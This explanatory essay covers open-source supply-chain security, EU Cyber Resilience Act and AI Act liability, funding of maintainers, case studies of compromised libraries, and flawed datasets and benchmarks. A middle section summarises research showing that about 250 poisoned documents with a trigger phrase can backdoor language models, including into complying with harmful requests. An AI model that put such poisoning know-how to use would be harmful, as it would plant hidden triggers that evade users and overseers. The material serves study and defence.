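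A rise of 394% means nearly five times as many vulnerabilities, but the number of distinct flaws probably grew much less. Lawson counted vulnerabilities "across all repositories", so the total may include the same flaw once for every repository it affects. Submissions to the national vulnerability database run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rose by only about a third over the same period. Lawson adds that the Linux Foundation's data now cover more projects, that the CRA may have led firms to check their components more carefully, and that some findings may be false alarms.

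Even a modest increase in reports can overwhelm a volunteer. Suppose the volunteer has five hours a week for the library, reading a report takes one hour, and fixing a real flaw takes another four. If half the reports describe real flaws, one report a week takes three hours on average, and five take 15. If the AI tools improved until every report described a real flaw, five reports would take 25 hours, because the volunteer would have to fix every flaw reported.

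Before AI made it cheap to search for flaws, a researcher who reported one had usually given the project many hours of free expert work. Now a company may spend very little on the search, while a volunteer still has to spend an evening on the repair. AI can write repairs too, but someone who understands the library has to check them before they reach thousands of products.

### The dispute between FFmpeg and Google

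This change led to a public argument in 2025 over FFmpeg, a free library that plays and converts many kinds of video and audio. Volunteers write much of it, and companies including Google use it. Google's AI system Big Sleep found a flaw in the code that reads a video format from LucasArts games of the 1990s. FFmpeg's developers fixed it, but complained that a very rich company was using AI to find flaws in volunteers' code and expecting the volunteers to fix them. They wanted Google to send fixes with its reports or pay for the work.

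Google's disclosure deadlines added to the pressure on maintainers. Its Project Zero team normally publishes the details of a flaw after 90 days, even if the developers haven't fixed it. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it publicly names the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw. Maintainers of libxml2 and curl have also complained about the burden of security reports.

People who defended Google pointed out that the flaw existed whether or not Google reported it, and that attackers can use AI tools too. An old format can still be dangerous, because an attacker can send someone a file in that format and FFmpeg may recognise and open it automatically. Google also gives open-source projects free automated testing through its OSS-Fuzz service.

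The disagreement partly depends on whether Google is acting as a researcher or as a product maker. An independent researcher who finds a flaw helps users by reporting it, and might report fewer flaws if each report had to include a repair. A company that sells a product containing the flaw has to deal with it anyway. Under the CRA, it must share with the maintainer any repair it writes, but it could instead remove the old format from its own copy without writing a repair.

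Companies have since offered more help with repairs. In October 2025 Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an AI system that writes security fixes, and said it had contributed 72 of them to open-source projects. The $12.5 million announced in March 2026 was partly meant to help maintainers cope with AI-generated reports.

In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to an unreleased AI model to find and fix vulnerabilities. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The project does not oblige a company that finds a flaw to repair it, and maintainers still have to review what they receive.

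### Influence, neglect and unanswered failures

Funders can change what a project does. Lührsen and colleagues note that companies that give money to open-source foundations often get seats on their boards. Companies can also influence public funding. Linux Magazine's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Gains Traction* reports that GitHub's policy team commissioned the study behind the proposed EU fund. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, relies on a great deal of open-source software and would benefit if taxpayers paid for its maintenance.

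Governments also attach conditions to their funding. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation gave up a $1.5 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, which would have paid for tools to screen new PyPI packages automatically. The terms would have restricted diversity programmes across the whole foundation and let the government reclaim money already spent. In January 2026 the foundation announced $1.5 million over two years from Anthropic, mainly for security. Rejecting the government's terms left it more dependent on a company that uses Python heavily.

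The German agency seems to interfere less. Funded projects told Lührsen and colleagues that it discussed milestones with them but left them to make the technical decisions. Still, public money can pay for work that companies might have funded themselves. In December 2026 the agency agreed to pay €464,160 to improve how the FreeBSD operating system handles "important enterprise workloads", according to Dickison (2026) in *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise*. Anyone can use the improvements, but large businesses may benefit most.

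Paying some contributors can also affect those who remain volunteers. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) warns that money may change people's incentives and the balance between paid and voluntary work. One pilot project paid junior developers to learn maintenance while the senior ones continued unpaid. This may have worked well there, but senior developers on another project might have resented it and left.

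Obscure components are likely to go unfunded. A fund that selects for wide use will choose PyPI long before a specialised library for measuring distances, even if an error in that library could injure someone. Domenech Burin puts the German fund's portfolio at 187 projects. Paying the pilot's €200,000 for each of the roughly 700 packages with the greatest effect on PyPI would cost €140 million, about seven times the agency's 2024 budget, and would still leave out more than 99% of packages. The agency's staff try to find less visible projects, but they can only consider those they hear about.

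Datasets and evaluation tools fit these schemes less easily. The survey for the EU fund covers reusable components, tools, protocols and standards that other software relies on. A widely used test program might qualify, but a collection of warehouse photographs probably wouldn't. The German fund, however, has supported OpenStreetMap, whose main product is map data.

Payment also doesn't settle who answers for mistakes. If the agency hires a specialist to audit the volunteer's library and the specialist misses the rounding error, the specialist may have broken a contract with the agency. But the injured worker isn't a party to that contract, and the volunteer's licence still disclaims liability. Supporters of public funding can reply that the detector firm must compensate the worker, so the agency only needs to pay for the audit, not for any mistakes in it. However, the firm's liability doesn't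 ensure that anyone audits the volunteer's next release, and the agency's contract may have ended by then.

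## Which party could have prevented known library compromises

Auditing one version of a library does not protect users from malicious code in the next. Between 2022 and 2026, attackers got malicious code to users of PyTorch, XZ Utils, Ultralytics and LiteLLM, sometimes within hours of stealing a key. The projects and PyPI published reports detailed enough to work out who could have stopped each attack. These reports rarely include the cost of prevention, so comparing costs requires rough estimates.

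### A name that nobody had registered

PyTorch's developers offer a stable version and a "nightly" build that contains each day's unfinished work. In December 2022, the nightly build for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own server. But the usual installer, pip, installed PyPI's copy of a package whenever there was one. The developers hadn't registered the name torchtriton on PyPI, so a stranger was able to register it and upload a package that copied files and login keys from users' computers. Pip then began to install that package instead of the developers' own.

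PyTorch (2022) learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December and warned everyone who had installed the Linux nightly build since 25 December. Users of the stable version were safe. Even on affected computers, the malicious code ran only if a program explicitly loaded the package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. The security company Wiz (2022) reported that the stranger later claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data.

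PyTorch's developers could have registered the name on PyPI for free in a few minutes. They did so afterwards with an empty package and renamed the real one. Nobody else could have acted as easily. PyPI's administrators could not have known which names a project uses on its own server, and a product maker would have had to study how pip chooses between two servers. Product makers could, however, have avoided nightly builds, which hardly belong in a finished product. PyTorch's developers didn't lack money, since Meta and the Linux Foundation supported the project.

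### Stolen keys and weak release processes

Ultralytics publishes software that finds objects in images, which the warehouse firm might well have used to build its detector. On 14 August 2024 the researcher Adnan Khan reported a flaw in Ultralytics' automated process for handling proposed code changes. The developers fixed it the same day, but an update ten days later brought it back, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

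On 4 December an attacker used the flaw to put a hidden cryptocurrency miner into an official release, which stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. The next version, released a few hours later, also contained malware and stayed up for an hour. On 7 December the attacker uploaded two more versions directly to PyPI, where they stayed for about eight hours.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the 7 December Ultralytics versions to an access key that still worked, possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. Trusted publishing hadn't stopped the 4 December release, because the attacker had got into the process that the project had told PyPI to trust. The signed records helped investigators narrow the search, since they showed that the official process had published the 4 December release, while the 7 December versions had no such record.

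Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers, detected the mining and suspended some users' accounts. One suspended user complained publicly less than three hours after the release, but the release stayed on PyPI for more than nine hours after that. The known harm was fairly small, mostly wasted computing time and blocked accounts.

Ultralytics could have prevented all of this with little work. An automated test for the flaw Khan had reported might have taken an engineer an afternoon to write, and revoking the old key would have taken minutes. PyPI could have made it less likely that the old key stayed active, and its staff proposed looking for keys that projects stopped using after adopting trusted publishing.

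The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began in Trivy, an open security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their own code before each release. LiteLLM lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface, so the computers that run it often hold valuable access keys. According to Akamai (2026), attackers stole an access key from Trivy and used it about three weeks later, on 19 March, to tamper with the scanner.

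On 24 March, LiteLLM's release process fetched the Trivy security scanner without specifying a version, as Snyk describes in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. The scanner passed LiteLLM's publishing key to the attackers, who uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys from any computer that installed them.

The reports differ on how long the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible, because PyPI ran the server and applied the quarantine. LiteLLM itself advised anyone who had installed the library during a window of more than five hours to check for the malware. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times.

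The malware was discovered because of a mistake by the attackers. It started so many copies of itself that computers crashed, according to Trend Micro. The software company FutureSearch (2026) was the first to report it to PyPI. Callum McMahon, who sent the report, had used Anthropic's AI model Claude to confirm the malware and decide what to do, according to Willison (2026). PyPI received the report 79 minutes after the upload and acted 72 minutes later. Without the crashes, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

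LiteLLM's developers could have prevented the attack by pinning the version of Trivy they used, which takes one line in a configuration file. Trusted publishing, which they adopted after the attack, would also have left no long-lived PyPI key to steal. Trivy's developers could have stopped the attack earlier by securing their own process, which would have protected other projects too. The same campaign compromised Telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services, whose malicious versions stayed on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

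PyPI could limit the damage partly because Alpha-Omega, a fund started by Microsoft and Google, supports the posts of the two security specialists who worked with LiteLLM and Telnyx on the response.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM's developers built a new release process with stronger controls and began signing their Docker images, which are ready-made copies of a program with everything it needs to run. In October an attacker took over the new process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the failure to 27 May, when the master key to an internal tool ended up in a public file. The team noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it.

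The attacker used the key on 10 October, more than four months later, and found a second key inside the tool. The second key gave control of all LiteLLM's code repositories. On 21 October LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published a malicious version. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but the team had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release fixes more often. Wang points out that the attacker had enough access to remove the rule anyway.

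PyPI stopped distributing the version after about 1 hour 45 minutes. The malicious Docker images stayed up for almost an hour longer because the team had to wake the people who could remove them. In March, users of the official Docker image were safe because its developers had pinned the versions of everything inside it.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports an estimated 49,000 downloads. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud passwords to see which AI models the accounts could use. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by then, though a victim might not know of one or prefer not to announce it.

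The October attack weakens the case for relying on registries, because checking the signature would have correctly shown that the release came from LiteLLM's official process. The attack strengthens the case for placing a duty on publishers, at least when they are companies, because only LiteLLM knew that the key had leaked and only LiteLLM could revoke it.

### A volunteer who handed over control

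Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. From April 2022 other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and should let someone else take over. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project".

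The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) shows that the attacker, known as Jia Tan, could change XZ's official code by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. Two days later, Jia Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing of XZ. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in.

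Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test system were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and traced the delay to the backdoor. He announced the discovery on 29 March, 34 days after the release, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Few systems had the backdoor by then, and most of those were running test versions of Linux. Hamer and colleagues found no sign that the attacker had used it. They attribute this luck partly to Linux distributions such as Debian, which try new versions on volunteers' machines before releasing them to everyone.

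Registry controls that work against stolen keys would not have helped, because Jia Tan was a genuine maintainer with a genuine account. A legal duty on Collin, an exhausted volunteer, might have made things worse, because the fake accounts already demanding faster work from him could also have said that the law required it.

A funder could have paid someone trustworthy to share the work. At an assumed €60,000 a year, a part-time maintainer would have cost €140,000 for the period from Jia Tan's first contribution until the backdoor, about 28 months. That is very little compared with the harm a backdoor in much of the world's server software could do. But nobody knew in 2021 that XZ was the target, and doing the same for 700 important projects would have cost €98 million. A careless funder might also have hired Jia Tan, who seemed the best candidate.

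Hamer and colleagues compared the attack with ten widely used frameworks for securing software supply chains. None included paying for the upkeep of open-source projects, so a company could have followed all ten without doing anything to relieve Collin.

The distributions had easier options. The program that handles remote logins doesn't use XZ itself, but Debian, Fedora and others had modified it to work with another part of Linux, which brought XZ in. Arch Linux had not made this change. Jia Tan had also put one essential piece of the backdoor only in the packaged release, so a distribution that built XZ from the public source code would not have activated the backdoor.

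Arch switched to building XZ from the public code within a day of the discovery. Making that switch earlier would have taken each distribution some engineering time, and it would not have ruled out the compromise. Jia Tan also controlled the public code and could have put the missing piece of the backdoor there, though someone would have been more likely to see it.

### An ordinary mistake

Most faults are introduced by accident, and attackers become involved only after somebody finds them. The best-known example is in Log4j, a library that records what a program does. In 2013 a contributor proposed a feature that accidentally let outsiders run their own code on computers using the library. Log4j's developers reviewed and accepted it. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation in November 2021, and the project published a fix in December.

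Attackers were soon using the flaw to install ransomware and steal data. The first fix was incomplete, so users had to update again.

For about eight years, anyone could have found the mistake in Log4j by examining the code. It involved no compromised key or malicious maintainer. A single expert review on behalf of all users would have been the cheapest way to find it, but individual firms have too little reason to pay for a check that benefits everyone. After the fix came out, the firms that used Log4j had to do the remaining work, because only they could update their own products.

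The rounding error in the warehouse example is much closer to the Log4j vulnerability than to any of the attacks. It would stay in the library until somebody checked the calculation.

### The cases compared

The table names the cheapest preventer in each case, judged with what everyone knows now.

| Case | Point of failure | Cheapest preventer | Who stopped it | CRA duty if fully in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
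| PyTorch, December 2022 | Package name free for anyone to take on PyPI | PyTorch's developers | PyTorch's developers | Steward: security policy, perhaps a report |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Exhausted volunteer gave an attacker control | Linux distributions; a funder for the takeover itself | Freund, then the distributions | None for Collin; due diligence for companies selling Linux systems |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Old flaw came back; old key still worked | Ultralytics | Users and Google Colab raised the alarm; PyPI no longer offers the versions | Free version: steward's policy and reports; paid version: manufacturer's duties |
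| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Unfixed version of a scanner; long-lasting publishing key | LiteLLM | PyPI, after users' reports | As for Ultralytics |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Leaked key still worked | LiteLLM | LiteLLM and PyPI | As for Ultralytics |
| Log4j, 2013–2021 | Reviewers missed a coding mistake | A funder paying for one shared review | Chen, Log4j's developers, then firms that updated | Steward's policy for Apache; manufacturers must fix their products |

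Publishers were the party that could most easily have prevented the compromise in four of the six cases. Those four cases involved three publishers (LiteLLM appears twice), all companies or well-funded projects, so they give little support for imposing a duty on volunteers. Collin, the one overworked volunteer, was the person least able to prevent a compromise.

The CRA's strictest duties apply to the paid versions of Ultralytics and LiteLLM, but most of the victims installed the compromised free packages from PyPI. As manufacturers of the paid versions, Ultralytics and BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, would have to distribute updates securely and could be fined if they didn't. For the free packages, they would probably be stewards, with lighter duties and no fines.

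The law's rule on components, Article 13(5), would not have covered the Trivy scanner either. It applies to components that a manufacturer builds into a product, and LiteLLM only ran Trivy while preparing a release.

The October attack came 40 days after manufacturers' reporting duties began. If BerriAI sold a product in the EU that included the malicious version, it may have had 24 hours to warn the authorities. A manufacturer that shipped the version in its own product could have had the same duty. Such reports help other firms respond, but they wouldn't have got the key revoked in May.

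The due diligence that the CRA requires of product makers looks weakest in the case of XZ. One suggested check is a component's history of updates. Before Jia Tan arrived, XZ was a slow project with one tired maintainer. Two years later it had regular releases and a second, very active maintainer, so a firm that relied on this check would have been more confident in XZ just before the backdoor appeared.

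Hindsight also makes the publisher's task look easier than it was. Revoking one key takes minutes, but nobody at LiteLLM knew in May that this key would matter, and a project has to keep track of every key it has ever issued. If 1,000 publishers each spent five hours a year on this, the total would be 5,000 hours. If 2,000 product makers each spent one hour changing their installers to wait before accepting new releases, the total would be only 2,000 hours, and the change would cover all 1,000 libraries. When many possible attacks are considered instead of one known attack, product makers may be able to prevent compromises with less work than publishers.

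### Why a yearly audit misses a short attack

If the detector firm examined all its components once a year, at a random moment, the chance of doing so during the roughly two and a half hours in March when the malicious versions of LiteLLM were on PyPI would be about one in 3,500. For the Ultralytics release that lasted 12 hours, it would be about one in 730. Even a daily check would have had only about a one in ten chance of coinciding with the LiteLLM attack.

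An audit might still find a malicious version that the firm had installed earlier and never replaced, but too late to prevent the damage, because attackers used the passwords stolen in October on the day they stole them. A list of known vulnerabilities has a similar weakness, because a malicious release appears on it only after someone discovers the attack.

Audits work much better against flaws that last for years. The XZ backdoor was public for about a month, so a yearly audit had roughly a 9% chance of coinciding with it. Log4j's flaw would have been present for about eight yearly audits in a row. In cases like Log4j, the difficulty was recognising the problem, not timing the audit.

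A yearly audit can also check how the firm installs updates, which matters more for short attacks than what the firm has installed on the day of the audit.

### Fixed versions

The simplest precaution is to stop accepting new versions automatically. A programmer can "pin" a library by naming the exact version to install. A lock file records the exact version of every package in the product, including indirect dependencies, along with a checksum for each file. The installer then rejects any file that doesn't match its checksum.

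A lock file made a week before each attack would have kept the detector firm from installing the malicious packages from PyTorch, Ultralytics or LiteLLM, provided nobody updated the file during the attack. Many users had no such protection. LiteLLM normally has around 1,700 installations a minute, which would be about 258,000 during the March attack. The 119,000 malicious downloads were 46% of that number, and PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all installations took the newest version.

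Pinning only the libraries a firm chose directly, known as its direct dependencies, is much less useful. In *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), He, Vasilescu and Kästner simulated a year of updates on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Pinning direct dependencies did not reduce a project's exposure to malicious updates, and it increased the exposure of projects with 498 or more dependencies. About a quarter of the GitHub projects in their sample were that large.

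This is partly because a firm can pin library B but can't control B's version requirements for library C. npm can also install several versions of a package side by side, so if the firm pins an old version of C and B requires a newer one, the product may end up with both. Python's installers normally keep one version of each package, so pinning may not increase exposure in the same way.

A lock file avoids this problem for a finished product because it covers the whole list. But a library can't pass its lock file on to the products that use it, so each product maker has to keep one. Someone also has to decide when to update the locked versions, and a firm that never updates them will keep flaws like Log4j's long after a fix is available.

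### A delay before updating

A firm can instead keep updating but wait until a version has been public for a while before installing it. PyPI gives three days as an example. The known malicious versions of Ultralytics and LiteLLM were all gone within 13 hours, so even a one-day delay would have kept them out.

In a larger comparison that supports this, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen accounts or keys to publish 41 malicious versions on npm and PyPI. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 versions (88%). The sample includes only discovered and documented attacks, so it may leave out quieter ones that lasted longer.

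Santos-Grueiro also tested a more selective defence. The installer pnpm can refuse a version with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier versions had, such as one without the usual signed record. This check only works if earlier versions had such evidence, as they did for 17.5% of the npm packages that attackers had targeted. It would have caught 17 malicious versions, but attackers could have added the evidence themselves in 15 of them. It also blocked legitimate software, including a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. A delay doesn't depend on evidence of origin, and it would have worked against LiteLLM's properly signed October release.

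A delay of a few days would not have protected anyone from the XZ backdoor, since 33 days passed between the release and Freund's first private report. Debian's method was safer because the wait was long and some people used the new version in the meantime. The backdoor reached Debian's "unstable" and "testing" versions, but not the stable version that most servers run.

Waiting to install an update is dangerous when it fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. PyPI therefore recommends combining a delay with a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot, a service that proposes updates to projects on GitHub, skips the delay for security updates by default, so a firm using it can receive urgent fixes immediately while still delaying other updates.

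Package manager developers could make this decision for most firms by delaying new releases by default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) lists five package managers that offer a delay, and pnpm has applied a one-day delay by default since version 11. This default protects firms that have never heard of the setting, although pnpm will still install a newer version if it finds no suitable older one.

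He and colleagues found a similar advantage in coordination. In their simulations, pinning dependencies inside 100 carefully chosen npm packages reduced the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%, and the reduction could reach 75% if npm also let packages pass their pinned versions on to the products that use them. Someone would have to keep the 100 packages up to date.

If everyone waits, though, fewer people will be using a new version when it is most likely to be malicious. If downloads came at a steady rate, users downloaded the bad versions of LiteLLM about 62,000 times in March before the first report. Suppose it always takes that many downloads for someone to notice. If 90% of users waited a day, the first report would come after about 13 hours instead of 79 minutes, still in time to protect those who waited. If 95% waited, it would come after about 26 hours, when their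 computers would already have begun to install the malware.

Researchers who scan new releases can find malicious code before it harms anyone, so the real delay would probably be shorter. PyPI relies on these researchers, many of them outside the organisation, to report what they find. As more firms adopt a delay, their safety depends more on somebody paying for that work.

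## Why datasets and evaluation tools are harder to assign than software

A firm that installed a malicious version of LiteLLM could replace it with a clean one in minutes. A correction to a dataset takes much longer to reach the warehouse, because the detector firm has to retrain its model, test it again and send it to every customer.

Evaluation tools cause a different difficulty, because their faults can make other products look safe.

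### Faults that stay in the model

In February 2020 Roboflow, which sells tools for preparing images, checked an open driving dataset from the online education company Udacity. It found problems in 4,986 of 15,000 images, about a third. The dataset lacked labels for thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists. During training, a model treats anything without a label as background, so missing labels train it to ignore the people and vehicles it should detect.

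Roboflow corrected the labels and published its own version, much as another programmer can take over an abandoned library. But no installer would fetch the new version for people who had already trained a model on the old one, so they had to hear about the problem and decide to retrain.

Roboflow could find these errors by looking at the pictures. The lack of crouching people in the dataset is harder to notice, because every label may be right. Someone would find that fault only by comparing the pictures with what people do in a warehouse, and the same dataset might suit a shop that counts customers at its entrance.

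The people who made a dataset may also have left the organization that released it. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of faces, and told the *Financial Times* that the employee who ran the site had left the company. Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, which contained video of people on its campus, around the same time.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined about 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third collection of faces. Both withdrawn datasets were still available through copies and derived datasets, and researchers were still publishing work that used them. Taking down the official page had also removed the most obvious place for a warning.

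LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, handled its withdrawal better. It took the dataset down in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory's findings, and in August 2024 published a cleaned version without 2,236 links that the Stanford researchers and child-protection organisations had identified. People with derived datasets could compare them with the new version and remove the same links.

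That repair took eight months and changed only datasets. An older version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION data, stayed on Hugging Face until Runway removed it that same week. The company called the removal part of a planned retirement of old research models. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

Tracing has improved somewhat since these cases. Hugging Face keeps a dataset's version history beside its description, and in 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring machine-readable descriptions of new datasets submitted to its datasets track. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data that names the main public datasets. Such summaries would have made it easier to find the models trained on LAION-5B. The pedestrian detector isn't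 a general-purpose model, so the firm doesn't have to publish a summary for it.

### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

Someone can also deliberately plant a fault in training data, which researchers call poisoning. Earlier studies assumed an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would need an impractical number of documents to poison one.

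*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. A typical one began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random words and word fragments. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

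A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish is fairly harmless, and leading commercial models are much larger than these. But Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they further trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. In another experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly.

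A product maker can't rely on checking a sample of the data to find poisoned documents. Suppose a dataset has 200 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the firm reads 10,000 chosen at random. Its chance of seeing even one poisoned document is about 1.2%. It would have to read about 555,000 to have an even chance. Testing the finished model may not help either, because the model behaves normally unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

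A dataset's publisher may not control its contents. LAION's datasets are lists of links with captions, so what people download depends on whoever owns the linked websites. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that some of those websites' domain names had expired and were for sale. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

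A publisher can prevent this attack by recording a checksum for every image when it collects them. Anyone who downloads the images later can then reject those that have changed, just as an installer rejects a library that doesn't match its lock file. But the checksums don't reveal images that were already harmful when the publisher collected them.

### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers data and weights

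The CRA defines software as computer code, which probably keeps the university's photographs out of the rules for stewards. This definition also affects the manufacturer's duty to check components, because the law, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system.

The European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 interprets "computer code" as machine code, the binary instructions that a processor executes, or source code, the instructions that programmers write. Photographs are neither, so the duty to check components probably doesn't extend to image datasets. EU database law makes a similar distinction. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* quotes recitals that describe databases as collections of texts, images, numbers and other data, and exclude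 the computer programs used to make or run them. But that law protects database makers' investment, so it supports this reading of the Cyber Resilience Act only by analogy.

Model weights, the parameter values a model has after training, are a harder case. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls them "just numbers" and explains that a computer needs separate inference software to use them. On this view, the weights are data that the inference code reads.

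The opposing argument is that weights determine what the software does. In *Back to basics*, a comment on the technology news site LWN, acarno (2025) contrasts weights with an icon in an email program. Changing the icon doesn't affect whether the program can read email, but changing a model's weights can substantially alter how the whole package works.

The CRA's wording favours the first view. A digital map can also change where a delivery robot goes, but few people would call it computer code. Under this view, though, whether the CRA covers a model could oddly depend on its file format, because a pickle file can contain executable instructions and a safetensors file can't.

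This matters less once a model is part of a product. The manufacturer must secure the whole product, so if an attacker can use a hidden trigger to make the detector ignore people, the manufacturer has to deal with it, however the law classifies the weights. The law firm CMS believes that a business that builds an AI model into a product and sells the product under its own name is the manufacturer and owes due diligence on the model. It also regards fine-tuning (training an existing model further) as a strong sign that a business has substantially modified a product and so taken on a manufacturer's duties.

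The definition matters more to a company that publishes only weights, because it has no CRA duties for them if they aren't software. If they are, its duties depend partly on the licence. The draft guidance counts software as free and open-source only when its source code is public and everyone may use, change and redistribute it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that leading open models often come with special licences that fall short of the usual open-source standard. A company that gave away such a model to attract paying customers might therefore be its manufacturer, with full duties, rather than its steward.

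The European Commission's general advice on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) doesn't settle whether datasets and model weights count as products. *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) gives mobile apps, firmware, printer drivers and operating systems as examples of products, but neither datasets nor weights. In June 2026 the Commission told its expert group that it was working on separate guidance about how the CRA and the AI Act interact, which it tentatively aimed to adopt by the end of the year. The topics it mentioned were security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting, so the guidance may leave the status of datasets open.

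### What the AI Act requires

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The provider must also consider where the data came from, look for biases, identify gaps and take account of the setting in which people will use the system.

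This places the duty on the product maker. A firm that uses a free collection of old CVs to train software that ranks job applicants can't excuse a gap in the data by saying that a university assembled it. The firm also has no clear right to the university's help, because Article 25(4) exempts open components.

Meeting the CRA's requirements doesn't fulfil this duty. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that a high-risk system that satisfies the CRA also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, but that accuracy and robustness remain separate obligations. For example, a model that fails to detect crouching people is inaccurate even if it is secure against attack.

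Article 10's duties for systems such as recruitment software now won't start until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The article also covers only some products. It doesn't apply directly to the warehouse detector, which comes under the machinery rules, and the Commission has yet to decide whether those rules will include an equivalent.

Some firms will also struggle to comply because they can't see all the data their model was trained on. Suppose a recruitment firm downloads a trained model and fine-tunes it on its own 5,000 CVs. It can examine those CVs, but the model's publisher may never have released the original training data. In that case, the firm can test the model for the effects of gaps in that data but can't check the data for them.

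*Position* (2025) argues that the AI Act's research exemption doesn't always cover researchers who publish code, models and data, and that uploading a model to certain repositories could turn it into an AI system. An AI system needs other components besides a model, such as a user interface, so adding a web page where visitors can try the model might turn it into one. A university that publishes only photographs has much less reason to worry about this.

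### A test that counts time-outs as passes

Article 10 covers the examples in a test but not how a program adds up the results, though a mistake in the adding can be just as serious as one in the examples.

Suppose the detector firm will sell its product only if the detector fails in no more than 3% of scenes. An open test program plays 1,000 recorded scenes and gives the detector half a second to answer each one. The detector misses the person in 20 scenes and doesn't answer in time in another 30. A forklift still waiting for an answer doesn't brake, so the detector has failed in 50 scenes, or 5%.

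But the program records a failure only when it receives a wrong answer, so it counts the 30 time-outs as passes and reports a failure rate of 2%. The firm then puts the detector on sale. Excluding the time-outs would have raised the rate only to 2.1% (20 failures in 970 scenes).

The error could also make a worse detector look better than a safer one. A competitor's detector that misses 35 people but always answers in time would get a failure rate of 3.5%. That figure is correct and the detector is safer than the firm's, but a customer comparing the two reports would choose the firm's. The error gives every slow detector tested with this program an advantage, which is largest for the slowest detectors.

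The foundation that publishes the program, or any firm that uses it, could easily expose the mistake by testing a dummy detector that never returns a result. All 1,000 scenes would time out, and the program would report a perfect score.

### Faults in widely used benchmarks

A similar check exposed a fault in τ-bench (tau-bench), an open benchmark for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. In its airline tasks, an agent must handle customers' requests according to the airline's rules. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent is supposed to refuse them.

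Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that τ-bench also accepted an empty response to these impossible requests. An agent that did nothing therefore succeeded on 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

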